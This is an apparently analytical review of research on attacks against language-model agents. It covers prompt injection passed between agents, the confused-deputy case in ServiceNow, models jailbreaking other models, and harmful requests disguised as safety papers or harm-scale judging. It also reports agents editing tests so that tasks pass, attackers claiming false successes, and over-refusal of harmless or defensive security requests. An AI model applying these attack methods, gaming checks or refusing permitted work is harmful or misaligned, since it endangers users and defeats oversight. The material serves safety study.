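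The large increases were among the models that had best resisted direct attacks. None of the six prompts worked directly on Llama 4, but four worked through another agent. The number rose from two to five for Claude 4 Opus, from one to four for Claude 4 Sonnet, and from three to five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. We would expect this pattern if safety training had made these models wary of users but not of other agents. Some of the increase could be chance, since a model with an unusually low score on six prompts will tend to score higher on any second test.

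Trust between agents may not explain the rise in compliance, even where the rise is real. Lupinacci and colleagues argue that trust is the only factor left, since the agents had the same internal structure in every test. But the direct prompts surrounded the commands with pressure and demands for haste, while the second agent received only the commands. The direct prompts therefore gave a model trained to spot manipulation more signs of it, and the Claude models did flag most of the prompts they refused as malicious. The second agent's system prompt also said that other agents would call on it to complete operations, and the direct version had no such statement. Either difference could have made the second agent more likely to comply without any special trust in other agents.

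A smaller test by the same researchers had the opposite result. They replaced the command line with a tool meant only for checking network connections and tried three of the models again. The direct and document attacks still worked on all three, by slipping extra commands into the tool's input. The attack through a colleague failed every time, because the second agent picked out the network address it needed and ignored the rest. The intermediate step protected the system, much as rewording may have protected the password in the password game. But this protection depended on the tool, and the attack worked on all three models again when the tool could legitimately run other programs.

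The later *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) varied the sender's identity more directly. The researchers built 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator could consult four subagents, one with a risky goal and three that worked for the user. The orchestrator saw a label for each subagent, which might give its model, whether that model was a top or cheaper one, or whether it was from the orchestrator's own model family. In some tasks the labels were false. The researchers tested eight orchestrators, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in three pieces of software for running agents, for a total of 16 systems.

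Swapping the family labels made the orchestrator nearly three times as likely to obtain the risky subagent's response. In one example, the user wanted to free disk space with an installed cleaning program whose script deleted far more than it should. With the labels reversed, the orchestrator assigned the job of running the program to an outside model labeled as a relative, and had its true relative only inspect the script. Another subagent checked the result after the deletion.

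Consulting more agents had limited benefit. When the orchestrator had to consult all four, a safer response was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%. When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still followed the risky one in 72% of cases on average.

The 72% figure is a plain average of the 16 systems' rates, which ranged from 48% to 100%, and it covers only runs in which a contradiction occurred. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs in which the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, or about 3% of the 27,826 valid runs. These rates were highest in systems that did little harm overall, perhaps because such systems rarely reach a contradiction and so have few cases to average. A model judged the runs, and its agreement with experts on a sample of 96 was good but not close to perfect.

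In all eight comparisons between a family's top model and its cheaper one in the same software, the top model scored lower for final harm, but no system scored zero.

This is the best evidence that current orchestrators respond to who seems to be speaking. In the worked examples, however, the researchers changed both the labels and the set of models behind them, so those examples can't show the effect of a label by itself. The evidence also compares one agent with another, so it is still unknown whether a current model would refuse a user and then obey another agent that sent the same words.

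### ServiceNow's agents

AppOmni found the same pattern, which it called second-order prompt injection, in ServiceNow, a commercial product that businesses use to handle support tickets and other internal requests. ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can find each other and share a task even if no developer has connected them.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, set up a ServiceNow user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and as that user filed a ticket containing hostile text. When an administrator had an agent categorise the ticket, the agent called a more powerful one, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the one the ordinary user could read. In other tests, Costello got agents to give administrator rights to a user and to send information out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

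The agents were confused deputies, meaning that they used the privileges of the administrator who had started the task to follow instructions from someone with far fewer privileges. An administrator reading the same ticket would presumably have found the text odd and left the confidential record alone.

Three default settings allowed the agents to recruit each other. The underlying model supported the discovery of other agents, agents published in the same place automatically joined the same team, and each agent was visible to the rest. The attack also required the agents' tools to run without a person approving each action. AppOmni does not list that among the defaults, so a company that kept the default settings was not necessarily exposed to the full attack. AppOmni advises companies to require approval for powerful tools and to keep agents with different duties in separate teams.

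According to AppOmni, ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and changed its documentation to explain it. The Hacker News also reported that the company considered the system was working as designed. On a general page about AI security, ServiceNow recommends that people monitor agents as they work and isolate them to limit the damage from a compromise, but it doesn't address this finding there.

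AppOmni had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a tool for monitoring ServiceNow agents and advertises it in the same article. Nobody else seems to have published a reproduction. MIT AI Agent Index's *AI Agents*, a catalogue entry on the product, lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident, and records no third-party testing of the agents. ServiceNow reportedly called the behaviour intended, which is some corroboration, because a company would be unlikely to say that about behaviour that didn't occur. But AppOmni gives no success rate, so we don't know how often the attack would work.

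### The cost of making agents suspicious

One response to these attacks is to warn the agents. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured how much protection a warning gives and how much it reduces ordinary cooperation. They simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a manager and one that operated a robot, and gave the manager a normal research task. After work began, they sent one of the other five agents a message intended to cause a destructive accident. The robot's operator would have to carry out the instruction, so the message usually had to spread from agent to agent.

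The agents seldom passed the attack on word for word. They rewrote it, often as an urgent notice of their own, and some of the rewritten versions still led to the accident, so the attack, unlike a password, could work without its exact wording.

The researchers compared two defences. The first was a safety instruction in every agent's system prompt. One version told agents to watch for jailbreaks, and the other also told them to warn their colleagues. The second defence was a false memory, which the researchers call a vaccine. They added to each agent's history a record of receiving a malicious message and handling it safely, either by refusing or by refusing and warning the others. The remembered attack had a different aim from the real one, so an agent couldn't succeed just by recognising it.

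The cooperation measure counts how many strange but harmless requests the agents accepted. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations.

| Defence | Simulations without the accident | Strange but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to be alert | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to be alert and warn others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
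| False memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions prevented about as many accidents as the better of the false memories. Each average covers 180 simulations, so the gap between 87.8% and 90.0% is only four simulations and could easily be chance. The difference in cooperation is much too large to be chance. The instructions reduced the agents' willingness to accept odd requests by between a quarter and two fifths, while the false memories did not measurably reduce it.

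The August 2024 version of GPT-4o is the extreme case. When instructed to be alert and warn others, it prevented the accident in every simulation, but it accepted only 16.7% of the harmless requests, down from 91.7%. A test of security alone would have given it a perfect score. In a working system, this over-refusal would lead agents to turn down each other's requests whenever a task was a little unusual.

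GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse when instructed to be alert and warn others, avoiding the accident in 24 of 36 simulations, compared with 31 of 36 without any defence. With so few simulations, the difference may be due to chance, and no other model did worse with an instruction than without one. The effect of false memories also varied. GPT-4o mini avoided the accident half the time both with no defence and with a false memory of only refusing, but 86.1% of the time with a false memory of refusing and warning others.

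It isn't clear why the memories have so few side effects. An instruction to watch for attacks doesn't limit what the model should suspect, so the model may become suspicious of anything unusual. A memory contains one obviously malicious request and one sensible answer, so it may not change how the model handles other requests. Peigné and colleagues did not test this explanation against others.

Their measure of cooperation is narrow, as they acknowledge. It tests whether agents accept strange requests, not whether they get research done, and some refusals might do the laboratory no harm. The attacks were also simple and not adapted to the defences. An attacker who knew the agents' false memories could try a message that looked nothing like them. The result favours false memories over general warnings for these models and attacks, but it doesn't show that such memories would work against a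 determined attacker.

Other proposals try to make trust more selective. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) suggests that each agent track how trustworthy the others have been and use that record to accept, reject or question their messages. This could help against an agent that repeatedly lies, but it would help less against a confused deputy, because the browsing agent that passes on a hostile page is honest and may have been reliable until then.

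Relying on agents to recognise danger themselves would be risky. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models may be unable to assess how vulnerable they are to agents that abuse their trust. Mao and colleagues got their most consistent improvement by hiding the identity labels, which gave the orchestrator less reason to favour one subagent over another. Having the orchestrator verify a response before acting on it helped only when the surrounding software passed back enough evidence to check. An orchestrator that receives only a subagent's summary can't compare it with the original page or file, even if it has been instructed to be suspicious.

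## Language models that write jailbreaks for other models

In the attacks on working systems, people wrote the hostile text and agents spread it. A language model can also write the attack. Most commercial models refuse outright requests to help jailbreak another model, so an attacker has to get past that refusal first or find a model that doesn't refuse.

### The refusal and the ability behind it

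Language models are trained to refuse to write jailbreaks, much as they are trained to refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but they still know about persuasion, cover stories and earlier jailbreaks. If a model stops refusing, it can use that knowledge on any model it can exchange messages with, including a copy of itself.

Breaking a model's refusal to write jailbreaks is unusually useful to an attacker. Someone who wants forbidden answers on many subjects would otherwise have to find a way past the target's safety training for each one. Once a model agrees to write jailbreaks, the attacker has broken the only refusal they need to break by hand and can leave the rest to the model. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, by Jeremy Kritz and colleagues at Scale AI, calls this an overlooked failure of safety training. It matters most when a model's refusal to attack other models is easier to break than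 its refusals to provide the harmful material.

A model that refuses to help build a bomb might plausibly still agree to write a jailbreak. Attacking a model to test it, known as red-teaming, is ordinary safety work, while hardly anyone has a good reason to want a working bomb. The attacking models in the Scale AI experiment were told, truthfully, that they were helping to test safety, so Kritz and colleagues consider it debatable whether the models' behaviour was misaligned. People who only claim to be doing research can give a model the same justification.

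A model can also be willing to write jailbreaks but bad at it. In a preliminary test on 50 harmful requests, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, once jailbroken, got GPT-4o to comply with nearly all of them. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded on at most 20%. GPT-4o and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored badly, for different reasons. GPT-4o agreed to attack but wrote poor attacks, possibly because the instructions didn't suit it. The June version of Sonnet kept going back to refusing after it had agreed, because of its safety training.

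### Attacks on other models and on copies of the attacker

For the main experiment, the researchers used 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests for testing models. Each attacker planned an approach, held a short conversation with the target, reviewed what had gone wrong and tried again. The attacker had nine broad strategies written by people and up to ten attempts with each, so a request could take up to 90 conversations. The attackers were bad at assessing their own results and claimed success when the target had written something that looked alarming but was harmless, so the researchers counted a success only if two separate prompted judges accepted it.

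The table shows the share of requests for which each attacker eventually succeeded.

| Attacker | Against Gemini 1.5 Pro | Against GPT-4o | Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Against Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.0% | 93.0% | 24.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.5% | 91.0% | 14.5% | 93.5% |
| At least one of the two | 96.5% | 98.5% | 29.5% | 100.0% |

Human testers succeeded against GPT-4o on 98% of requests. The gap between people and the better model is thus about ten requests out of 200, although the people followed a different procedure, so this was not a contest with equal effort on both sides. The gap between the two attacking models is only four requests. (The paper's abstract gives their two figures the wrong way round.)

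Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted these attackers far better than the other targets did, but a method that tries a very large number of variations of a prompt had a reported success rate of 78% against it on a similar set of requests. A small model with extra training against jailbreaks showed a similar pattern. The Gemini attacker succeeded on 32.5% of requests and people on 51.7%, while the best automated method without a conversational attacker reached 83.3%. An attacker model that argues like a person seems to share some of a person's limits, so good resistance to it is poor evidence of resistance in general.

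Gemini 1.5 Pro's 91% success rate against itself is perhaps the strangest result. The attacker and the target had the same weights and safety training, and differed only in the text each had received beforehand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded against itself on only 14.5% of requests, so self-attacks did not work well for every model in early 2025. A later version of the paper reports that newer models were more successful at jailbreaking copies of themselves. We would expect this if models were improving faster as attackers than in their safety training, but better instructions to the attackers could also explain it.

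Jailbreaking a model to make it attack other models may also make it less competent. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five models and found that, on four of five benchmarks, more capable models lost less competence. The strongest models lost almost nothing when recalling facts, but still did somewhat worse on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning. Planning an attack over several turns presumably needs reasoning, so jailbroken models may be worse at it, but none of the benchmarks tested how well models write jailbreaks.

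### Negotiating with a model that has a planted weakness

A model may also attack another without making a request that looks harmful. In *Jailbreaking is Incentivized in LLM-LLM Interactions*, a project from the October 2023 hackathon that produced the password games, Sheshadri, Brinkmann and Levoso studied two models haggling over the price of goods such as phones and televisions. They trained the seller, a version of GPT-3.5, on about 400 examples in which it agreed to whatever the buyer asked for if the buyer's message ended with a certain phrase. They then told some buyers about the phrase.

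The buyers used the weakness to get lower prices, and GPT-4 exploited it better than GPT-3.5. In one pair of example conversations, GPT-4 bargained a $1,000 television down to $900 without information about the weakness and to $500 with it. The researchers present the overall results as charts of final prices, without success rates, so it is hard to tell how large or reliable the difference between the two buyers was.

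This part of the experiment doesn't fully support the paper's title. The researchers had told the buyer to use the phrase whenever possible, so it didn't have to discover that cheating worked or decide to cheat. GPT-4's advantage may come partly from following instructions better. A second experiment supports the title better. The researchers trained a GPT-3.5 buyer on examples in which the phrase had led to good deals, but did not mention the phrase in its instructions. The buyer still used it, and produced variations that had a similar effect on the seller. Once it had used the phrase in a conversation, it was more likely to use it again.

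Neither experiment required anyone to overcome a refusal. Asking for a discount is permitted, and the phrase contained nothing dangerous, so safety training gave the buyer no obvious reason to object. A rule against writing jailbreaks would help only if the model recognised the negotiating trick as a jailbreak. The experiment doesn't show how easily a model could find such a weakness itself, because the researchers planted this one and told the buyer how to use it.

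### Reasoning models as attackers

The Scale AI researchers had to jailbreak their attackers first. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, found that several reasoning models would attack without that step. They gave each attacker a system prompt with a harmful goal and advice on persuasion, then let it talk to the target for ten turns with no further help. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. They tested nine targets, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, with 70 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, drugs and weapons.

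Three models scored every reply for harm from 0 to 5, reserving 5 for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. Their average scores closely matched those of the three researchers on a sample of 100 replies. Neither the models nor the researchers could check whether all the instructions would have worked.

The study's overall success rate of 97.14% is easy to misread because it counts a request as broken if any attacker got the top score from any target at any point. With 36 pairings and ten replies per conversation, each request had 360 chances, and 68 of the 70 succeeded at least once. The share of individual replies that got the top score was much lower, from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime. But this measure understates the attacks' strength, because many replies came before the attacker had asked for anything harmful, and a user who wants instructions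 needs them only once.

Results for individual models are more informative, though they also count the best outcome over several pairings. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got the top score against at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. At least one attacker jailbroke DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests, GPT-4o on 61%, o4-mini on 34% and Claude 4 Sonnet on two of the 70 requests.

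The researchers ran two controls. In the first, they sent the harmful requests straight to the targets. The average harm score was below 0.5, and even the most compliant target, DeepSeek-V3, gave a top-scoring answer to only about 4% of requests. The conversations therefore made a large difference. In the second, they gave the attacker's instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and had it attack the targets using a random subset of the requests. Only four of its 900 prompts drew a top-scoring reply, and Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for high success rates.

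That conclusion seems too strong. Qwen3 235B is a reasoning model, yet the replies it got had a lower average harm score (0.55) than those DeepSeek-V3 got in the control (0.885). The two averages come from different sets of requests, however. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. So reasoning was not enough, and it doesn't appear to be necessary either, since Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet weren't reasoning models and still did very well in the Scale AI experiment. They had a procedure that made them plan, review and retry. My best guess at reconciling the studies is that reasoning models can do for themselves some of the planning that other models need a procedure for.

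The attackers were also only partly autonomous. A short instruction to jailbreak the target, without further advice, did not seem to work. The attackers mostly used the kinds of persuasion that their instructions suggested, such as flattery and claims of an educational purpose, and showed little creativity beyond them. A person still had to write good instructions once, but those instructions could then be reused against any number of targets with almost no further effort.

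The attackers' own safety training had some effect. DeepSeek-R1 often recognised that the jailbreak had worked, raised ethical objections and withdrew. By then the target had produced the harmful answer, so withdrawing prevented only follow-up questions. Grok 3 Mini instead kept asking the target for more detail.

### When attackers and targets both improve

Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which more capable models erode the safety of other models. Their experiment can't establish such a trend, because most of its attackers and targets were released around the same time. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, looked for a trend across more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They briefly fine-tuned 22 open-weight models to remove their safety training, so that they wouldn't refuse to act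 as attackers, and tested them against 29 targets using four established attack methods.

More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and modelled success against a given target roughly as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\delta,$$

where $p$ is the attack success rate and $\delta$ is the attacker's exam result minus the target's, with both on the same logarithmic scale as the left-hand side. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between targets, so a target with unusually strong safety training can have a lower $a$.

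Suppose, with invented numbers, that $a = 0$ and $b = 2$. An attacker as capable as its target then succeeds half the time. An attacker one unit ahead succeeds 88% of the time, one unit behind 12%, and two units behind about 2%. The formula predicts that a fixed attacker, including a human one, will become less effective against future models, while each stronger open-weight model will increase the danger to systems already in use. If attackers and targets improve at the same pace, $\delta$ and the predicted success rate stay the same, so whether there is an alignment regression depends on which attacker is paired with which target.

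The curve is a correlation and may not hold for future models. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam results predicted, which suggests that developers can make a model safer without making it more capable. Specialised training can also help an attacker. An earlier version of the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that attackers with only one billion parameters (weights) have jailbroken much larger models after such training. General knowledge is at best a rough proxy for skill at persuasion. Panfilov and colleagues found that results on the social science parts of the exam predicted success better than results in science and engineering.

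The closest evidence on current models comes from a different kind of test, not a replication of the reasoning-model study. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used open-weight Qwen models without safety training to attack three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judges, each from a different developer, called the answer harmful. The table compares two attack methods. One uses the target's replies to search for a working prompt, and the other rewords the request once to make it more persuasive. The table also gives success rates that exclude attempts where the target returned no answer at all.

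| Method and attempts counted | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Single rewording, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Single rewording, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

These rates are far below those for GPT-4o in the earlier experiments, but the requests, attackers, number of tries and judges were all different, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the targets. The low rates fit Panfilov and colleagues' curve, since the attackers had only 27 to 32 billion parameters and were probably much less capable than the models they attacked. The attackers still obtained hundreds of harmful answers from each target.

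Fable 5.1's much worse result for single rewordings is surprising because it is the newest of the three models. Franco used a newer attacker for it than for the other two, which may explain part of the increase. But under the search method, requests endangering children succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, which a better attacker alone would not explain. The new version seems to have become safer in that respect but less safe against single rewordings.

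### The cost of a blanket refusal

A result like that is a good reason to let models test other models. A developer cannot assume that a new version is as resistant as the old one, so it has to repeat the tests for each release, and people could not plausibly write hundreds of thousands of attacks each time. The tests also need repeating when the product changes, such as when a chatbot becomes an agent with tools, because this can change attack success rates. Dou and Yang (2026), in *AJAR*, had one model run three known attack methods against a small, old Llama model. When they gave the Llama model tools, one method's success rate rose from 51% to 56%, but another's fell from 76% to 55.5%.

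If every capable model refused to attack other models, testers would have to use weaker ones, as Franco did. Going by Panfilov and colleagues' curve, a developer can infer little from a weak attacker's failure about what a strong attacker could do. A model could therefore look safer than it is because no equally capable model would attack it in testing.

The refusal has some value because it stops people who ask once and give up, and it may keep many people from using the most capable commercial models, which would make the best attackers. But it can't stop someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safety training, and the Scale AI experiment shows that a skilled person could get past it in commercial models too. It reliably stops only people who respect the rules, many of whom are legitimate testers.

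Kritz and colleagues warn that, even in a legitimate test, an attacking model may push a target with internet access or the ability to run code into causing real damage, and they want such tests run only in isolated environments. They published their general method but kept the prompts private. Hagendorff and colleagues share their attackers' instructions only with researchers who make a reasonable request. Restricting access to the prompts makes the experiments harder to copy but doesn't change what the underlying models can do.

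Hagendorff and colleagues want developers to train models against being used as attackers, while Panfilov and colleagues want developers to measure a model's ability to attack before they release it. A developer could do both, but the measurement would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Otherwise a model that attacks badly would get the same low score as one that declines to attack, even though only the first would still be harmless after somebody jailbroke it.

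## Harmful requests presented as safety research or evaluation

An attacker can give a model the same reasons for needing harmful text as a legitimate tester would, and the model usually can't check them. So an attacker can ask for forbidden content as part of a task about safety, such as completing a summary of a paper on jailbreaks or illustrating a scale of harmfulness. In these cases the model writes the harmful content itself rather than attacking another model.

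Such tasks are plausible because safety work needs harmful material. Someone building a filter for threats needs examples of threats to check that it catches them. A request for such examples can therefore bring a model's competing objectives into conflict. But a request framed as safety work also tends to be longer, more academic in tone and less like the requests in safety training, and any of these differences might explain why it succeeds.

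### Harmful questions inside summaries of safety papers

In *Paper Summary Attack*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) embedded harmful questions in condensed versions of real papers. They knew from an earlier finding that models readily accept information from outside sources, especially academic papers, and suspected that a paper could also lead a model to answer a harmful question.

A preliminary test used ten papers from each of six subjects. Papers on the safety of language models worked best on all four models tested, but often by a small margin. With GPT-4o, the success rate was 52.5% for safety papers and 45.6% for physics papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, as the attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases with safety papers and never with papers on any other subject.

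The main experiment used 100 harmful questions and separated papers about attacks from papers about defences. The researchers tried each question with six papers of one type and counted a success if any of the six worked. GPT-4o judged the answers on a five-point scale, and only the top score counted.

| Model | Papers about attacks | Papers about defences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 100% |
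| Llama 2 7B | 98% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 98% |

The paper's abstract highlights attack success rates of 97% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 98% on DeepSeek-R1, but only papers about defences worked on Claude. GPT-4o and Llama 2 were instead vulnerable to papers about attacks.

Several kinds of defence paper each worked on its own against Claude in 80–98% of cases, so the six tries per question can't explain most of Claude's result.

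### Asking for examples on a scale of harm

In the Bad Likert Judge attack, the attacker asks a model to act as a judge of harmful text, then to write example texts that would get different scores. The example for the highest score may contain the forbidden content. Unit 42 tried this on six models with 1,440 test cases, and withheld the models' names to avoid giving a false impression of particular developers.

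The attack worked about a third of the time on one model and 70–90% of the time on the other five. Plain requests for the same content almost always failed on five of the six models, but succeeded 59% of the time on the other, which evidently had weak safety training.

Unit 42 gives the average increase over plain requests as "more than 60%" in its summary and as more than 75 percentage points in the main text. The larger figure can't be right, because the attack's average success rate was only about 70%. The results for individual models imply an increase of 55 to 60 points.

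The researchers also turned on content filters, which are separate classifiers that check the prompt and the response, and set them to their strictest level. They report that this lowered the success rate by 89.2 percentage points, but no model's success rate was that high without the filters. They presumably mean a relative reduction of 89.2%, which would leave the attack working about 7% of the time. Unit 42 acknowledges that filters can block harmless requests, but doesn't say how often that happened in its tests.

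The comparison with plain requests can't show that the role of judge was responsible, because the attack also took at least two turns, and the researchers sometimes added one or two more to ask for extra detail. To isolate the effect of the role, they would need to compare the attack with an equally long conversation without the judging.

### Authority, distraction or conflicting aims

In the preliminary test by Lin and colleagues, GPT-4o gave harmful answers in 45.6% of cases with physics papers but only 4.8% with geography papers. Ten papers per subject is a small sample, but a gap that large suggests that academic authority is at most part of the explanation, because the subject should matter little if models simply trusted academic writing.

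Unit 42 suggests that long or demanding tasks can make a model overlook its safety rules. Length alone can't explain the results for Claude, because attacks using summaries of attack papers succeeded 0% of the time and those using summaries of defence papers succeeded 97% of the time, though the summaries had the same structure and presumably similar lengths. Irrelevant text of the same length would be a cleaner control, but Lin and colleagues don't report one. They also don't report how often the models answered the 100 questions when asked plainly. This hardly matters for Claude, because all 600 attempts with attack papers failed, but some of the other models might have answered a few of the questions anyway.

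In the most informative control, the researchers told the models that summaries of attack papers came from defence papers, and vice versa. On Llama 3.1, attack papers worked much better when presented as defence papers, and defence papers worked much worse when presented as attack papers. The model was therefore responding partly to the stated purpose of the text. The researchers say GPT-4o and Claude followed a similar pattern, but this is hard to interpret for GPT-4o because attack papers had already worked better on it with the correct labels.

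Competing objectives could explain the result for Llama 3.1, since a defensive purpose gives a model a better reason to help, but they don't explain why defence papers didn't also work better on GPT-4o and Llama 2. Developers may have trained some models to be wary of text that looks like an attack, and this wariness may not have extended to text about defence. That would be mismatched generalization, which the results for Llama Guard seem to support. When the researchers used it to filter prompts, the success rate of attack papers against GPT-4o fell from 92% to 44%, but that of defence papers fell only from 43% to 42%. A classifier has no task to help with, so its failure looks more like an inability to recognise the harm than a conflict between aims.

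Lin and colleagues also looked at which words were most likely partway through a model's processing. When a model is going to refuse a request, these tend to be negative words, such as apologies. For the paper summaries, they were positive or neutral, as they are for harmless questions. This is a rough way to interpret a model's internal state, but the result also suggests that the model failed to identify the request as harmful.

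The study didn't test whether the academic style mattered separately from the content. Rewriting the same summaries in informal language would help to show whether it did. In *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, the programmer Simon Willison describes research by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell on a different attack, which uses hostile text written in the style of a model's own reasoning. When they reworded the text to remove the style but keep the meaning, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

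### Newer models that recognised the harm

A later experiment provides stronger evidence for competing objectives. In *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models programming projects that would not run until the model supplied missing data, which had to be harmful text. One project tested a safety classifier, and such tests normally require unsafe examples.

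The main experiment used three projects and four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. GPT-4o gave the resulting text its top score for harm in 82–100% of cases when the models were given the whole project in one prompt, and in 72–94% when they worked on it as agents. The single-prompt version averaged 92%, compared with 51% for the most effective established jailbreak the researchers tried. They also report causing the failure in Claude Fable 5.

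Reasoning records from one model show that an agent can recognise the text as harmful and still write it to satisfy the program's checks, as we would expect if the aim of finishing the task had outweighed the rule against the content. With the paper summaries, the model may not have recognised the harm at all, so the two attacks probably work for different reasons.

Wu and colleagues suggest that agents are vulnerable because they gradually discover that a task needs harmful text and then act on their own conclusion. That may be true of some models, but Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 produced harmful text less often as agents than in response to a single prompt. Sonnet 4.5 produced it slightly more often as an agent, and GPT-5.2's rate hardly changed.

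Giving the model an acceptable way to stop would test the competing-objectives explanation. *SafeRedirect* (2026) proposes an instruction that explicitly allows the model to fail the task and gives it a specific refusal to output instead. If this reduced harmful output more than an equally long warning without the permission to fail, pressure to finish the task would be the likely cause of that output.

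Wu and colleagues built 53 projects and kept each one only after at least one of five open-weight models had produced content in it that the same model refused to write when asked directly. They also made the test files read-only, because some agents had avoided the problem by changing the tests. The high rates therefore show what an attacker can construct and, as the researchers say, don't measure how common the failure is in normal use.

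### Whether the answers were dangerous

A prompted judge can detect whether an answer appears to do what the attacker asked, but it may not detect whether the instructions would work. In Lin and colleagues' scoring, an answer had to carry out the forbidden request fully to receive the top score, but a confident procedure with one crucial step wrong might still receive it.

A threatening message does harm when someone reads it, so a judge that recognises it as threatening has checked most of what matters. Instructions for a weapon are dangerous only if they are accurate, so a judge must also check their accuracy. The studies combine both kinds of request in a single success rate, which is better evidence about threatening messages than about weapon instructions.

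Safety framing also makes jailbreaks harder to evaluate. A model asked to illustrate the top of a harm scale may write something that looks as alarming as possible, and a judge that looks for alarming text will score it highly. Unit 42's evaluator did reject some empty compliance. When the researchers tried to extract system prompts from six models, five gave relevant but generic replies, which the evaluator counted as failures. But a generic reply is easier to detect than a faulty chemical procedure.

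*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* avoids this problem by using exam questions with known answers. Jailbreaks reduced performance by 33.1% on average for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. Most of the jailbreaks disguised their text with ciphers, which weaker models struggled to decode. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced performance by less than 10% for models from Claude Sonnet 4 onwards. This suggests that a capable model's answers would also stay mostly accurate under an attack written in ordinary academic prose, although jailbreaks that added more text tended to reduce performance more.

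### Refusing people who do security work

If developers made models refuse anything that resembles an attack, the models would also refuse some requests from people who defend against attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 real examples from a US student competition in defending computer networks. Models refused requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system (closing its weaknesses before anyone attacks) and 34.3% of requests for help with analysing malware.

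All of these were authorised defensive tasks. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models reacted to how closely the requests resembled harmful text instead of reasoning about the user's purpose or authority. They warn that an autonomous agent working on defence may be unable to rephrase a refused request as a person can.

On some models, text about defence helped harmful questions get through, so vocabulary seems to be a poor guide to whether a request is harmful or harmless. The competition didn't cover research on jailbreaks, so refusal rates for such research may be different.

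Reasoning about purpose would not fully solve the problem either, because an honest researcher may ask for the same text as an attacker. Wu and colleagues found that training a safety classifier on the harmful data from their projects improved it, so a model that refused to produce that data would have denied defenders useful training material.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement over what counts as defensive work led Anthropic to suspend a commercial model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released it on 9 June with classifiers intended to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's protections. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality,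 so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the research paper, which Anthropic had shared with her privately, and discusses it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. By her account, Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but agreed when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". They then manually turned its output, in several steps, into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this normal defensive work and says it was not a bypass.

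The two accounts may describe the same output, since a script that tests a fix by attempting the attack the fix is meant to stop would also demonstrate the exploit. Neither account is independent of Anthropic, although Moussouris told *The Atlantic* that the company wasn't paying her.

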